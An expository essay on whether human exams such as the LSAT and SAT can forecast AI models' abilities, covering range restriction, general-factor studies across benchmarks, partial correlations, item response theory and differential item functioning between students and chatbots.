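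Ku also improved the smallest model's LSAT results, mainly in Logical Reasoning, using official explanations for just 209 LSAT questions. He used the explanations to train a copy of the model to grade reasoning, then had the original model answer each question five times and let the copy pick the best attempt. A student who improved after reading 209 explanations might also have become a more careful reader of arguments. Ku's experiment doesn't show whether the same happened to the model, because he tested it only on the LSAT.

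Sühr and colleagues give an example from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers 57 subjects, with 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Training a model on legal questions could raise its average score considerably, but they write that it would be absurd to conclude that its general intelligence had gone up.

### Range and ceiling

A regression line is reliable only across the range of scores used to fit it. GPT-4's 163 on the LSAT is well within that range, since thousands of law students have similar scores. The scores of the small DeepSeek models, which got just over half of the questions right, are also well within it.

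The best recent models get the maximum score. A perfect score shows that a model can answer this kind of question, but not how far its ability exceeds what the test requires. Two models that score 180 on the LSAT could differ greatly in ability. Two people with that score could too, but so few people get it that this hardly affects the forecast for students.

When models score close to 100%, their order is mostly luck. Kimi K2 Thinking was the only model in Ku's main comparison to answer all 77 questions correctly, yet it came fifth on the larger set of older questions, with 97.2%. If it had a 97.2% chance of answering each question correctly, it would get a perfect score on about one 77-question test in nine (0.972⁷⁷ = 0.11). By the same calculation, GPT-5, at 98.8%, would get a perfect score on about two in five. When Ku changed the wording of the prompt, Kimi K2 Thinking got 76 and then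 74, and DeepSeek-R1 got all 77.

The top five models differed by only 1.6 percentage points on the older questions. This is an extreme case of range restriction. Even if the ability to reason about arguments strongly affects how well models do legal work, differences in LSAT scores this small could barely reveal that effect among these five. Range restriction is also becoming a problem on the Korean math exam, where GPT-5 Codex got a perfect score under several combinations of language and format, although no model outside the GPT-5 family did.

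A harder test would spread the models' scores out again. But a new test has no record of predicting anything, so researchers would have to collect data on later outcomes from scratch.

### What the outcome requires

The SAT and LSAT predict grades partly because they test reading and reasoning, which college and law school also require. An AI system that drafts contracts or answers legal questions also has to read closely, so this condition partly holds for AI.

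The condition holds only in part for a language model, because much of a student's grade depends on things that a model doesn't do or does very differently. Students miss classes, get ill and run out of time before a deadline, which accounts for some of the variation in their grades but doesn't apply to a model. Models also fail in ways that are rare among students, such as inventing a court case and citing it confidently. A federal judge sanctioned three lawyers in Wyoming for citing fake cases that an AI system had generated, as Sühr and colleagues recount. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so the test gives a model little opportunity to make this mistake.

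*Bye-bye, Bluebook?* (2025) tested an AI model on a task that law students do but the LSAT doesn't contain. Many law reviews, the journals that students edit, choose new members through a competition that tests legal writing and the detailed rules for citing sources. The model scored below every successful candidate at four of five schools and above only one at the fifth. Its standing among law students varied a great deal from school to school. At one school it ranked 131st of 291 applicants, better than average but well below the cutoff of 58th, and at another it ranked 133rd of 157. Failing to get in doesn't show that the model was incompetent, because most students fail too.

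The biggest difference between students and models is how much they learn after the test. An admissions test is useful because the student hasn't taken the course yet. First-year law grades measure how much contract law a student has learned since taking the LSAT, and a good score suggests that she will learn quickly. A model's developer usually fixes its weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, before releasing it. OpenAI lists as one of GPT-4's limitations that it "does not learn from its experience". A deployed model can use a document it is given, and some systems keep notes between sessions, but this is different from a year of study.

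A test score can at most forecast how well a model with fixed weights already does other tasks. The model's training data may include more contract law than a student reads in three years. If so, the LSAT is an indirect way to find out how the model would do on a contracts exam, since one can give it the exam today.

### Is it a mistake to give models human tests?

In a paper they revised in May 2026, Sühr and colleagues argue that reading a model's score as a measure of a human trait is an "ontological error", meaning a mistake about what kind of thing one is measuring. This is a stronger objection than saying that the forecast is uncertain. They compare it to strapping a heart rate monitor to a robot's arm. The monitor may show a number, but the robot has no pulse, so a reading of zero wouldn't mean that it had died.

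Sühr and colleagues have two main reasons. The first is population mismatch. Psychologists chose the questions and estimated the loadings using people, and the loadings may be different for models. Sühr and colleagues report that a question about inventiveness from a personality test had a much lower loading for GPT-4 than for people. The second is construct mismatch. Even if the loadings matched, the trait itself may not apply to models, because psychologists developed the concept by studying people, who have bodies and social lives. Sühr and colleagues want researchers to identify the traits on which models differ and build tests for those.

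They also reject the common argument that a model has human-like traits because its average score resembles the human average. On a personality test with answers from 1 to 5, people average close to 3. A model that gives the same answer to every question will also average close to 3, because such tests phrase some questions in reverse. A similar average is therefore weak evidence that the model has the trait.

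The argument is strong against claims that a test score measures a model's personality or intelligence, but less convincing as a general objection to giving models the LSAT. A robot clearly has no pulse, but nobody has shown that models lack whatever ability the LSAT measures. Sühr and colleagues themselves write that one cannot prove that models lack personality and can only test whether the human measurement model fits. The inference from score to trait is therefore unsupported, rather than a category error. And unlike a robot's "pulse", 76 correct answers out of 77 are a real achievement, whatever produced them.

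### Differences among people and processes within one

*The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003), by Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden, distinguishes between explaining how people differ and explaining what happens inside one person. A general factor calculated from thousands of students' scores describes how those students differ, but it doesn't follow that any one student has a general factor at work in her head when she solves a problem.

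The correlation across people can even be the opposite of the relationship within one person. People who type fast tend to make fewer mistakes than people who type slowly, because both speed and accuracy come with practice. But if one typist speeds up, she makes more mistakes, so advice based only on the correlation across typists would be bad for her.

Ku's results contain a milder example with models. Across the eight models, those that did much better in Logical Reasoning also did much better in Reading Comprehension. But within GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, turning off the written working mostly hurt Logical Reasoning. So we can't tell from the pattern across models how a developer's change to one skill in a particular model will affect another.

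The correlation between students' test scores and their other skills comes from how thousands of students differ in ability, schooling and effort, not from how any one student reasons. A model could therefore solve every LSAT question exactly as a good student does and still lack the skills that usually accompany that performance, so similar reasoning is not enough to extend the forecast to AI.

If the correlation among students doesn't depend on a particular process inside each student, then a different process inside a language model is not a reason to reject a forecast based on its score.

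### Can a score forecast without a human-like mechanism?

A forecast needs only a stable relation between the score and the outcome in some population. In Rothstein's example, the value of the parents' car would predict a student's grades, although no one thinks it measures her ability. LSAT scores could likewise predict which models do good legal work, even if the questions measure something different in models than in people. Researchers would fit a new regression line to models instead of using the students' line, so they wouldn't need measurement invariance between people and models.

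Sühr and colleagues partly accept this. They discuss Moritz Hardt's argument that benchmarks have been valuable because the ranking of models on one dataset often holds on others. When researchers rebuilt the test sets of two well-known image benchmarks, the models' accuracy changed but their order stayed about the same, and a stable order is enough to choose the better of two models.

But they add that rankings are reliably stable only among models trained on the same data, and that in some studies the models that did better on the original data did no better on the new data, or did worse. Competing companies train their language models on different data and mostly keep it secret. So models that rank higher on the LSAT might also rank higher at legal work, but this has to be tested.

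The check would also need more models than it might seem. Suppose researchers measured 30 models and found a correlation of 0.6 between their LSAT scores and the quality of their legal work. If the models were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.3 to 0.8. If they were close variants of only eight original models, they would provide little more evidence than eight independent models, and the interval would run from about −0.2 to 0.9.

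The relation would also have to hold as developers change how they build models. The leading models in Meta's 2024 comparison missed about 20% of the LSAT questions. The best reasoning models Ku tested missed 1% to 3%, after training that rewards correct answers to questions like these. A line fitted to the earlier models could easily overestimate how much better the later ones are at other tasks.

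## Are skills correlated across AI models?

AI models that do better on one test tend to do better on others, and the correlations are usually higher than they are in people. Researchers found this by giving many models many tests and correlating the scores, as Spearman did with people. Examples of uneven performance have still persuaded many people that a model's skills are unrelated. GPT-4, for instance, scored in the 89th percentile on SAT Math but did no better than guessing on the AMC 10.

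### What the studies found

Most of the evidence comes from the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's ranking of language models that anyone can download. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) started with 3,862 of these models. Many were near-copies of one another, so the researchers removed the most similar ones and kept 591. They grouped the leaderboard's questions into 12 tests of reasoning, math, reading and specialized knowledge. All 66 correlations between the tests were positive.

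Three later studies used the leaderboard's second version, which covers 4,576 models and six benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) compared 19 sets of questions from one of the six, BIG-Bench Hard, across 4,395 models. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) compared scores on all six benchmarks. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analyzed answers to individual questions to find out whether the benchmarks measure one ability or several.

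Krakauer instead collected published scores for models from large developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Nineteen models had scores on all five main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school math, competition math, programming and science.

The table shows how much of the variance lies along a single dimension. In people, the usual share is 40–60%.

| Study | Models | Tests | Share on the first dimension |
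|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% |
| Sha and Zhao | 4,576 | 6 | 76% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

Kearns's figure is a share of only the variance the tests have in common, so it is higher than it would be by the other studies' measures.

Hardy and colleagues compared six possible structures for the leaderboard and prefer one with a general factor and a smaller, separate factor for each benchmark. This structure also predicted held-out answers well. The structure in which the six benchmarks measure unrelated abilities fit the correlations worst. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) also found a general factor in the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks.

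Average correlations were also high, at 0.73 in Ilić and Gignac's data and 0.64 in Kearns's. Krakauer reports an average of 0.82 across eight benchmarks, with all 28 pairs positively correlated. Eight benchmarks do form 28 pairs, but the paper in one place attributes the 28 to six benchmarks, which form only 15, and in another counts 15 pairs among five benchmarks, which form 10.

Models' skills are correlated, but the studies are less independent than they look because three of them analyzed mostly the same models. The leaderboard also didn't include the SAT, the GRE or the LSAT. Its results therefore make it likely that a model's exam scores correlate with its other scores, but they don't show how strongly.

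It is also too early to say that models have a stronger general factor than people do. Ilić and Gignac put the average correlation between people's mental tests at 0.45 to 0.50, well below the 0.73 they found for models. However, nine of their 12 tests come from one benchmark, MMLU, and the three knowledge tests among them correlate at 0.98 or 0.99. Most of the tests were also long, and models don't get tired, so the scores were very reliable, which raises correlations. Among the six shortest tests, the average was 0.63. People's scores on the verbal parts of a standard intelligence test correlate at 0.55 to 0.60, so the gap is much smaller when the tests are similar.

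The structure beneath the general factor looks less like the one found in humans. Ilić and Gignac found the general factor and a single extra factor for knowledge and reading. They had expected four narrower abilities taken from theories of human intelligence, but that model didn't produce a usable solution.

### Models that are better at everything

In a sample of language models that spans several years, skills can correlate strongly because newer models score higher on nearly every test. Newer models usually have better training data and methods, and developers have spent more computing power on training them. The same thing would happen if a researcher tested children aged 5 to 15 on reading, arithmetic and throwing a ball. Scores on all three would correlate strongly, because older children are generally better at each. Psychologists avoid this problem by comparing people of about the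 same age.

Researchers can estimate how much of a correlation comes from a shared trend by calculating a partial correlation. This is the correlation that remains between two measures, x and y, after subtracting what a third measure, z, predicts about each:

r(xy, holding z fixed) = (rxy − rxz × ryz) / √[(1 − rxz²)(1 − ryz²)]

If two benchmarks correlate at 0.80 and each correlates with release date at 0.85, the shared trend alone would produce a correlation of 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225. The partial correlation, which controls for release date, is (0.80 − 0.7225) / (1 − 0.7225) ≈ 0.28. Among models released at the same time, a high score on one benchmark would be only a weak sign of a high score on the other.

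In Krakauer's data, release date accounts for 47% to 72% of the variance in each of the five benchmarks. After Krakauer subtracted a straight-line trend over time, the average correlation between benchmarks was still 0.71, and the first component captured 77% of the variance, down from 90%.

Krakauer compares the 0.71 with the raw average of 0.82, but the 0.82 appears to be the average for the set of eight benchmarks. If one component captures 90% of the variance in five benchmarks that count about equally, their average correlation must be about 0.87. The fall from about 0.87 to 0.71 is therefore somewhat larger than Krakauer suggests, but still far smaller than in the worked example.

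Models released at the same time can differ in size. Anthropic released Claude 3 in three versions, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, designed to range from cheap and fast to most capable. Differences between such versions would still make skills look correlated after Krakauer's adjustment for release date.

Kearns adjusted for model size directly. For each of the 19 sets of questions, he fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's score from its number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. He then correlated the differences between actual and predicted scores across the question sets. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after this adjustment.

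Kearns concludes that the general factor is best understood as a stand-in for model size. This is about half right, since size accounts for 47% of the variance in his largest factor. Much of the rest may reflect other things that make a model better overall, such as more training text. The number of parameters is a crude measure of what went into a model, so the remaining 0.48 isn't necessarily evidence of a general ability.

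Kearns's other evidence that the single large factor was an illusion created by size is weaker than he suggests. When he transformed the scores to allow for the S-shape and added size to his statistical model, the dominant factor was replaced by two large factors, with 41% and 36% of the shared variance, and a smaller third one. But he got almost the same split, 41% and 37%, when he transformed the scores and left size out, so the transformation, rather than size, seems to have broken up the factor. He also let his factors correlate with one another, so some of what all the tests share may have moved into those correlations.

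Hardy and colleagues found a clearer link with model size. Their general factor rose steadily with the number of parameters, even after they adjusted for who submitted each model and how that person tuned it. Most factors specific to one benchmark hardly rose. The main exception was the factor for MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge in 14 subjects. This fits the idea that larger models store more facts.

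Whether model size is a confounder depends on the question. If larger models learn everything better, then size is a common cause of their skills. Some theories of human intelligence propose a similar role for a property of the brain. The skills would still share a general factor, even though its cause is known. But testing whether one skill helps with another requires comparing models of similar size, because otherwise size could produce the whole correlation.

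The correlation between two skills can change sign depending on which models are included. Across all 4,576 models, Sha and Zhao found a correlation of about 0.50 between MATH, a set of competition problems, and MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. Within a selected group of 188 models, the correlation was −0.64. Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal to model size, because larger models tend to be better at both tests, which hides a negative relationship within the selected group. They caution that the negative correlation is specific to that group, so it doesn't show that getting better at math generally makes a model worse at reasoning about stories.

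The right correlation for a forecast depends on what the forecaster already knows. Someone who has only a model's score on one benchmark can use the raw 0.80 from the worked example, if the model comes from the same population. Someone who knows the release date can forecast the second benchmark from that alone with a correlation of 0.85, and adding the first benchmark's score raises this only to 0.86. A college faces the same problem when it adds a test score to high school grades that already contain most of the same information.

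### Shared data and training for the test

Hardy and colleagues point out that many leaderboard entries were made by giving one of a few base models some extra training (fine-tuning) or by merging several models. If a base model is good at both math and reading, hundreds of models derived from it may be too, which makes the correlation between the two skills look more certain than it is.

Ilić and Gignac tried to remove near-copies, which reduces this problem but doesn't solve it. They got very similar results with 2,415, 1,599 and 591 models, so the closest copies didn't create the general factor. But they identified near-copies partly by name, and two descendants of the same base model can have quite different names.

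Krakauer notes that even models from competing companies learn from overlapping collections of internet text. If that text explains algebra and history well, every model that learns from it will do better in both. Shared data could lower the correlations between skills by reducing the differences between models, which correlations depend on. It could also raise them, because companies that collect more of the same data will do better on many tests at once.

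Developers also know which benchmarks people use to compare models, and they try to raise their scores on them. Suppose a company adds practice material for the ten best-known benchmarks to its training data. Its models' scores on all ten may rise together, and a researcher who looks only at those ten will see a stronger general factor. The models may not improve at tasks that have no published benchmark. The correlations among well-known benchmarks therefore probably overstate how well those benchmarks predict performance on tasks that developers haven't been trying to improve.

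Later training can also improve some skills while weakening others. Hardy and colleagues separated the general factor from the factors specific to each benchmark, then compared both across models tuned in different ways. Models tuned to follow instructions in a chat format did much better on the factor specific to IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, and worse on the one specific to MuSR. The researchers suggest that training a model to follow instructions may impair its more flexible reasoning. They didn't tune the models themselves, so some other difference between the models could explain the pattern. The result is still a reason not to assume that training a model in one skill improves all the others.

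### Has the general factor become weaker?

Krakauer argues that models' skills have begun to grow less correlated since developers introduced reasoning models. On four benchmarks, the first component captured 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024. It captured 80% among seven released over the next six months, and 64% among four released after that.

The last figure shows very little because it comes from only four models, too few for a significance test, as Krakauer acknowledges. In his simulations with seven models and four unrelated benchmarks, the first component captured at least 64% of the variance about one time in twenty. With four models, it would do so more often. So 64% might indicate a weakened general factor, no general factor, or no change.

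Slightly better evidence comes from five benchmarks, on which the first component's share fell from 92% to 77% between the first two of these periods. But each period has only seven models. Krakauer points out that models have been approaching the maximum score on older benchmarks such as MMLU, so the fall could also reflect range restriction.

Krakauer also looks for trade-offs by removing the first component and correlating what remains of the benchmark scores. The five benchmarks then correlate at −0.24 on average, which he reads as evidence of specialization that the general factor had hidden. But an average close to this follows from the arithmetic. If the five benchmarks count equally toward the component, each model's five remainders add up to zero, so a model that is above zero on one benchmark must be below zero on at least one other. If the remainders also vary equally, their average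 correlation must be −0.25.

Competition math and science remain positively correlated at 0.59, and school math and programming at 0.53. This suggests that some models are better at hard reasoning and others at routine procedures. But the correlation between competition math and science fell from 0.92 in the first seven-model period to 0.13 in the second, so this grouping may not be stable.

### One number for each model

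If most differences between models lie along one dimension, a single number can summarize them fairly well. The research organization Epoch AI publishes one, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Epoch found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories and 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, which supports using one number to track overall progress. Epoch also found a second, smaller dimension, so two models with the same index can have different strengths.

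Sha and Zhao measure how much a single number leaves out. They calculate the effective number of dimensions in a set of scores from the variance along each principal component, λ:

effective dimensions = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

The leaderboard's six scores come to 1.7 on this measure, which runs from 1 (one component captures everything) to 6 (six unrelated components of equal size). BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro rank the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96, so averaging all six scores counts nearly the same information twice.

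A value of 1.7 leaves room for large differences in particular skills. The model with the highest average score on the six benchmarks ranked 441st of 4,576 models on MATH. That is in the top tenth, so its average score was a good guide to whether it was better than most models at math, but a poor guide to whether it was one of the best.

How well a single score summarizes a model's skills also depends on which models are compared. If two benchmarks correlate at r, the equally weighted average of their standardized scores correlates with each at √[(1 + r)/2]. For MATH and MuSR, r is 0.50 across the whole leaderboard, so the average correlates with each benchmark at 0.87. In Sha and Zhao's group of 188 models, r is −0.64 and the average correlates with each at only 0.42, so it would be a poor summary of either skill.

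A benchmark with more categories doesn't necessarily measure more abilities. MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects, from biology to economics, have an effective dimension of only 1.1, so a model that beats others in biology will usually beat them in economics too. BigCodeBench, a set of practical programming tasks, has about eight or nine dimensions that Sha and Zhao could distinguish from chance. A model's average programming score may therefore be less useful than the single label suggests for predicting whether it can do a particular programming job.

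### Forecasting one benchmark from others

A general factor should let researchers forecast a model's score on one benchmark from its scores on others. Ruan and colleagues tried this in 2024 with a method they call observational scaling laws. According to Kearns, they summarized the scores of 77 models on seven benchmarks with three principal components, then fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's score on a new task from those three components. By fitting the curve to weaker models, they forecast the scores of stronger ones more accurately than they could from model size or computing power.

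Kearns compared this approach with his own. He set aside one of the 19 sets of questions and summarized each model's performance on the other 18 with five numbers. He used the 80% of models that scored lowest on the omitted set to learn how those five numbers relate to scores on that set, then predicted the scores of the top 20%. He repeated this for each set.

The table gives the average squared error on those top scores after the S-shape transformation. The last column leaves out temporal sequences, a set of questions about when events could have happened, because it was so hard to predict that its errors dominate the averages.

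| Basis of the forecast | All 19 sets | Without temporal sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Model size only | 3.56 | 2.35 |
| Principal components, as in Ruan and colleagues | 1.47 | 0.99 |
| Kearns's factors | 1.16 | 0.89 |

Kearns presents his method as better than the principal components, but the difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of his method's advantage comes from temporal sequences alone. More importantly, both methods have less than half the error of a forecast based on model size. If the general factor were only a stand-in for size, a model's other scores would have added little to that forecast.

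The accuracy also varied a lot. With Kearns's method, the error ranged from 0.08 for questions about a table of penguins to 5.88 for temporal sequences. Both are multiple-choice reasoning tasks from the same benchmark, so even similar-looking tasks can be hard to forecast.

These forecasts are easier than the one an admissions office makes. For each missing set of questions, Kearns could learn the relationship from about 3,500 models' scores, and the format was the same as in the other 18 sets. Someone who wants to forecast how well a model will negotiate a settlement has no such collection of results. The high correlations among benchmarks make it reasonable to guess that a stronger model will do better, but they aren't enough to estimate how much better or how large the forecast's error will be.

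### Better than other models, or better than people?

Even an accurate forecast of this kind only predicts how a model compares with other models. Suppose models' LSAT scores correlate at 0.6 with the quality of the contracts the models write. A model that scores two standard deviations above the average model on the LSAT should then write contracts 1.2 standard deviations better than the average model's.

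Whether those contracts are good by human standards depends on how good the average model's contracts are. Suppose lawyers' contracts average 70 out of 100. If models' contracts average 40 with a standard deviation of 10, the forecast is 52, far below the lawyers' average. If models' contracts average 80 with the same standard deviation, the forecast is 92, far above it. The correlation is 0.6 in both cases, because adding 40 points to every model's contract score doesn't change how far any model is from the models' average.

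A forecast of a student's grades also shows where the student will stand among other students, because the line relating scores to grades and the average grade both come from the same reference population. A model's LSAT percentile, however, compares it with people on that test only. Predicting its percentile among people on a second test would also require knowing how models as a group compare with people on the second test.

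How models compare with people can change greatly with the form of a task. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three psychological tests for models and found that models' scores on them correlate positively with their scores on standard benchmarks. When the tests used text, the best models matched or beat people on all three. In one test, the test-taker must find hidden tokens without checking the same boxes again. In the harder version with images, several models scored close to zero on a scale from 0 to 1, although they could look back at all their earlier moves. Eleven people who had to rely on memory averaged 0.88.

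## Do test questions work the same way on models as on people?

A student who can solve the hard questions on a test can usually solve the easy ones too, so we can infer from her total score roughly which questions she got right and how she would do on others like them. We can infer the same from a model's total only if the questions that are hard for people are also hard for models.

### Difficulty and the item response curve

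Test makers call a question an item. The simplest measure of its difficulty is the share of test-takers who get it wrong, but this depends on who took the test. Psychologists therefore usually estimate difficulty and ability together, with a method called item response theory. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, the probability of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty, on the same scale. Plotting P against ability gives an S-shaped item response curve. A test-taker whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance rises to 88% if her ability is two units above the difficulty and falls to 12% if her ability is two units below.

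Suppose that Ana and Ben take a test with six questions:

| Difficulty | −2.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | right | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | 4 |
| Ben | wrong | wrong | right | right | right | right | 4 |

If the Rasch model holds, 55% of people who get four right have exactly Ana's pattern, and about one in 5,400 has Ben's.

A total of four corresponds to an ability of about 1.1, so the model gives both Ana and Ben a 96% chance of correctly answering a new question with a difficulty of −2 and a 29% chance on one with a difficulty of 2. These estimates are sensible for Ana. For Ben, they are probably too high on the easy question and too low on the hard one, because he has just missed the two easiest questions and solved the two hardest.

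In the Rasch model, a test-taker's total score contains all the information about ability that can be drawn from their answers, but only if those answers fit the model. The model also gives each question a single difficulty, so the easier of two questions must be easier for everyone.

### Are the same questions hard?

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, compared how hard questions from the SAT, the American medical licensing exam and Cambridge English reading tests were for students and for models. They used data from real test-takers to measure difficulty for students. To measure it for models, they gave the questions to 21 models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and fitted a Rasch model to the answers as if they came from a class of students.

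They then calculated a rank correlation, which would be 1 if students and models put the questions in the same order of difficulty. It was 0.39 for SAT Math, about 0.3 for SAT Reading and Writing and for the Cambridge questions, and 0.13 for the medical exam.

| | SAT Math | Medical exam |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with difficulty for students | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Questions that 90% of models got right | 55% | 76% |
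| The same, among the third hardest for students | 32% | 70% |
| Questions that most models got wrong, among the third easiest for students | 1.3% | 0% |

The correlations are low partly because nearly every model solved so many of the questions, which leaves little difference in difficulty between them. This can't fully explain the low correlations, because even if 76% of the medical questions had tied in difficulty for the models and the rest had followed the students' order exactly, the correlation could still have been about 0.75. The small sample of 21 models also lowers the correlations, because it makes the estimate of each question's difficulty less precise.

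The medical questions that were hardest for students were almost as likely as the others to be easy for models. Many of them are probably hard for students because they require an obscure fact, which is less of an obstacle for a model trained on a lot of medical text. In SAT Math, the hardest questions for students were clearly less likely than the others to be easy for models, so the difficulty rankings for students and models were more similar.

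As a group, these models rarely miss easy questions the way Ben does. Almost none of the questions that students found easiest were missed by most of the models. The models depart from the human order of difficulty mainly by finding hard questions easy, so a reader who knows only that a medical question is hard for students can't infer much about whether a model will miss it.

*RIDE* (2025) found similar agreement in math. It estimated the difficulty of 2,000 questions from 35 models' answers, and these estimates correlated at 0.34 with difficulty ratings from Art of Problem Solving, a math education company. Those ratings are judgments of how hard a problem is, rather than students' results.

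An earlier study, *GAOKAO-Eval* (Lei, Liang and colleagues, 2024), found a worse fit. It tested GPT-4o, Qwen2-72B and other models on China's college entrance exam. All were released before the exam, so they couldn't have trained on it. The Rasch curve had an R² of −0.23, meaning its squared errors were 23% larger than those from predicting the average score for every question. Some of the misfit may come from the difficulty ratings, which were based on human annotations and comparisons that language models helped to make.

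Test makers have a practical interest in these comparisons because trying out new questions on students is slow and expensive. Models would be a cheap replacement if the same questions were hard for them. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reviews attempts to use models this way. Models' answers can preserve much of the order of difficulty found with students, but how much varies widely between subjects and tests. On a Brazilian exam with 1,031 questions, ten models consistently underestimated the difficulty.

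In experiments by Li and colleagues, telling a model to behave like a weak student typically changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point. The models also weren't especially good at judging how hard questions were for students. GPT-5's estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.34 with the real difficulty values, compared with 0.44 for the older GPT-4.1. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) found that the newer GPT-5.4 tended to rate reading and writing questions as easier than they were.

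### Questions that favor people or models

Item response theory can also show whether one test-taker's answers are unusual. One measure counts the pairs of questions in which the test-taker missed the easier one and solved the harder one. Ana has no such pairs and Ben has eight.

Strugatski and Alexandron (2024), in *Applying Item Response Theory to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses*, used this count and three related measures to look for students who cheat with AI. They had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each take a high school chemistry test and the math part of a university entrance exam 20 times. On both tests and all four measures, each chatbot's answers departed from the expected order significantly more than students' answers did. The chatbots also differed from one another in their patterns of mistakes.

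Researchers can use differential item functioning to find which questions were responsible. They compare people and models who did equally well on the rest of the test, and check whether one group is more likely to get a particular question right. Test makers use the method to find unfair questions, such as a math problem that students with weaker English miss because of its wording. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023) proposed applying it to people and AI systems.

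Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, did so with the same chemistry test and a longer version of the entrance exam. They added GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet to the three older chatbots. One statistical method flagged 17 of the 22 chemistry questions, and a second flagged 10, of which six favored students and four favored chatbots. The second method also flagged 10 of the 40 entrance exam questions.

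Some of the gaps in chemistry were very large:

| Chemistry question | Students correct | Chatbots correct |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 92% | 48% |
| 7 | 97% | 67% |
| 15 | 78% | 37% |
| 16 | 43% | 92% |
| 17 | 48% | 98% |
| All 22, average | 71% | 76% |

Students and chatbots have similar average scores on the 22 questions, but the share of students who answered each question correctly correlates at only about −0.07 with the share of chatbots that did. With so few questions, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.4. Even 0.4 is far below what we would expect between two classes of students.

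The study gave each chatbot the whole test as a PDF, including questions with diagrams, and asked only for a list of final answers. A chatbot may therefore have missed a question because it misread a diagram, not because it lacked the chemistry knowledge. The difference matters for measuring the model's knowledge of chemistry, but it matters less to someone who has seen only the total score, which would have been misleading either way.

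A bigger weakness is that the 120 sets of chatbot answers came from six models, and 20 attempts by one model mostly reproduce the same strengths and weaknesses. In *Performance of ChatGPT on the Test of Understanding Graphs in Kinematics* (2023), ChatGPT took a physics test repeatedly, and its total scores varied much less than students' scores. It got some questions right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. Both chatbot studies therefore have less evidence about models in general than their sample sizes suggest.

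Difficulty can also change with the language, even when the test-takers are all models. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared English questions with translations. On MGSM, a set of school math problems, an average of 48% of questions became significantly easier or harder for models than their overall performance in that language would predict. On MMLU, 32% did, with the highest rate, 69%, in Swahili. Across both benchmarks, the average shift changed the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points. The Korean exam results showed that a model's total score can depend on the language of the prompt, and these results show that the order of questions by difficulty can change too.

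### Tests of personality and attitudes

Researchers have tested measurement invariance between people and models most directly with personality questionnaires. They compare how strongly answers to a question rise with the trait (the question's loading) in each group.

Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 a standard personality questionnaire 100 times. One question, meant to measure open-mindedness, asks how far respondents agree that they are inventive and find clever ways to do things. In a sample of 470 people, the question's loading on open-mindedness was 0.60. For GPT-4 it was 0.25, almost the same as the question's loading on neuroticism (0.24). Open-mindedness therefore accounts for 36% of the variation in people's answers, but only 6% in GPT-4's.

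This shows that GPT-4's answers did not vary in the way people's do, but the comparison is imperfect because the human loading comes from differences between 470 people and GPT-4's comes from differences between 100 attempts by the same model. The differences between attempts may be mostly chance in how the model picks each word. GPT-4 gave the same answer every time to 18 of the questions, so the researchers had to leave those out. If the same person filled in the questionnaire 100 times, the small changes in her answers wouldn't necessarily follow the human loadings either. A sample of many different models would be a better test.

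According to Sühr and colleagues, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested whether questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality predict how models behave on related tasks. The models' ranking on the questionnaires didn't match their ranking on the tasks well enough for the scores to be useful.

These two results are a reason to check human tests before using them on models, but they are not evidence that ability tests such as the SAT and LSAT fail in the same way. On a personality questionnaire, test-takers describe themselves, and a model can give a description that has little to do with how it behaves. An exam question has a correct answer, and a model that answers a thousand new algebra questions correctly can do algebra of that kind.

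### What people expect from a model's answers

Someone who reads that a model got a high LSAT score will usually guess what else it can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan studied this kind of guess in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). They showed people whether a test-taker had answered one question correctly and asked whether the test-taker would get another one right. They collected about 19,000 such judgments across 79 tasks.

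People's expectations were consistent enough for a computer program to predict them, but models didn't always behave as people expected. When mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model such as GPT-4 could do worse than a smaller one on the questions people chose to give it. People had seen the stronger model succeed, so they trusted it with questions it got wrong.

If a classmate solves a difficult algebra problem, it is reasonable to trust her with an easy one, because few people can solve hard problems but fail easy ones. Applying the same expectation to a model is a mistake unless the questions that are harder for people are also harder for the model.

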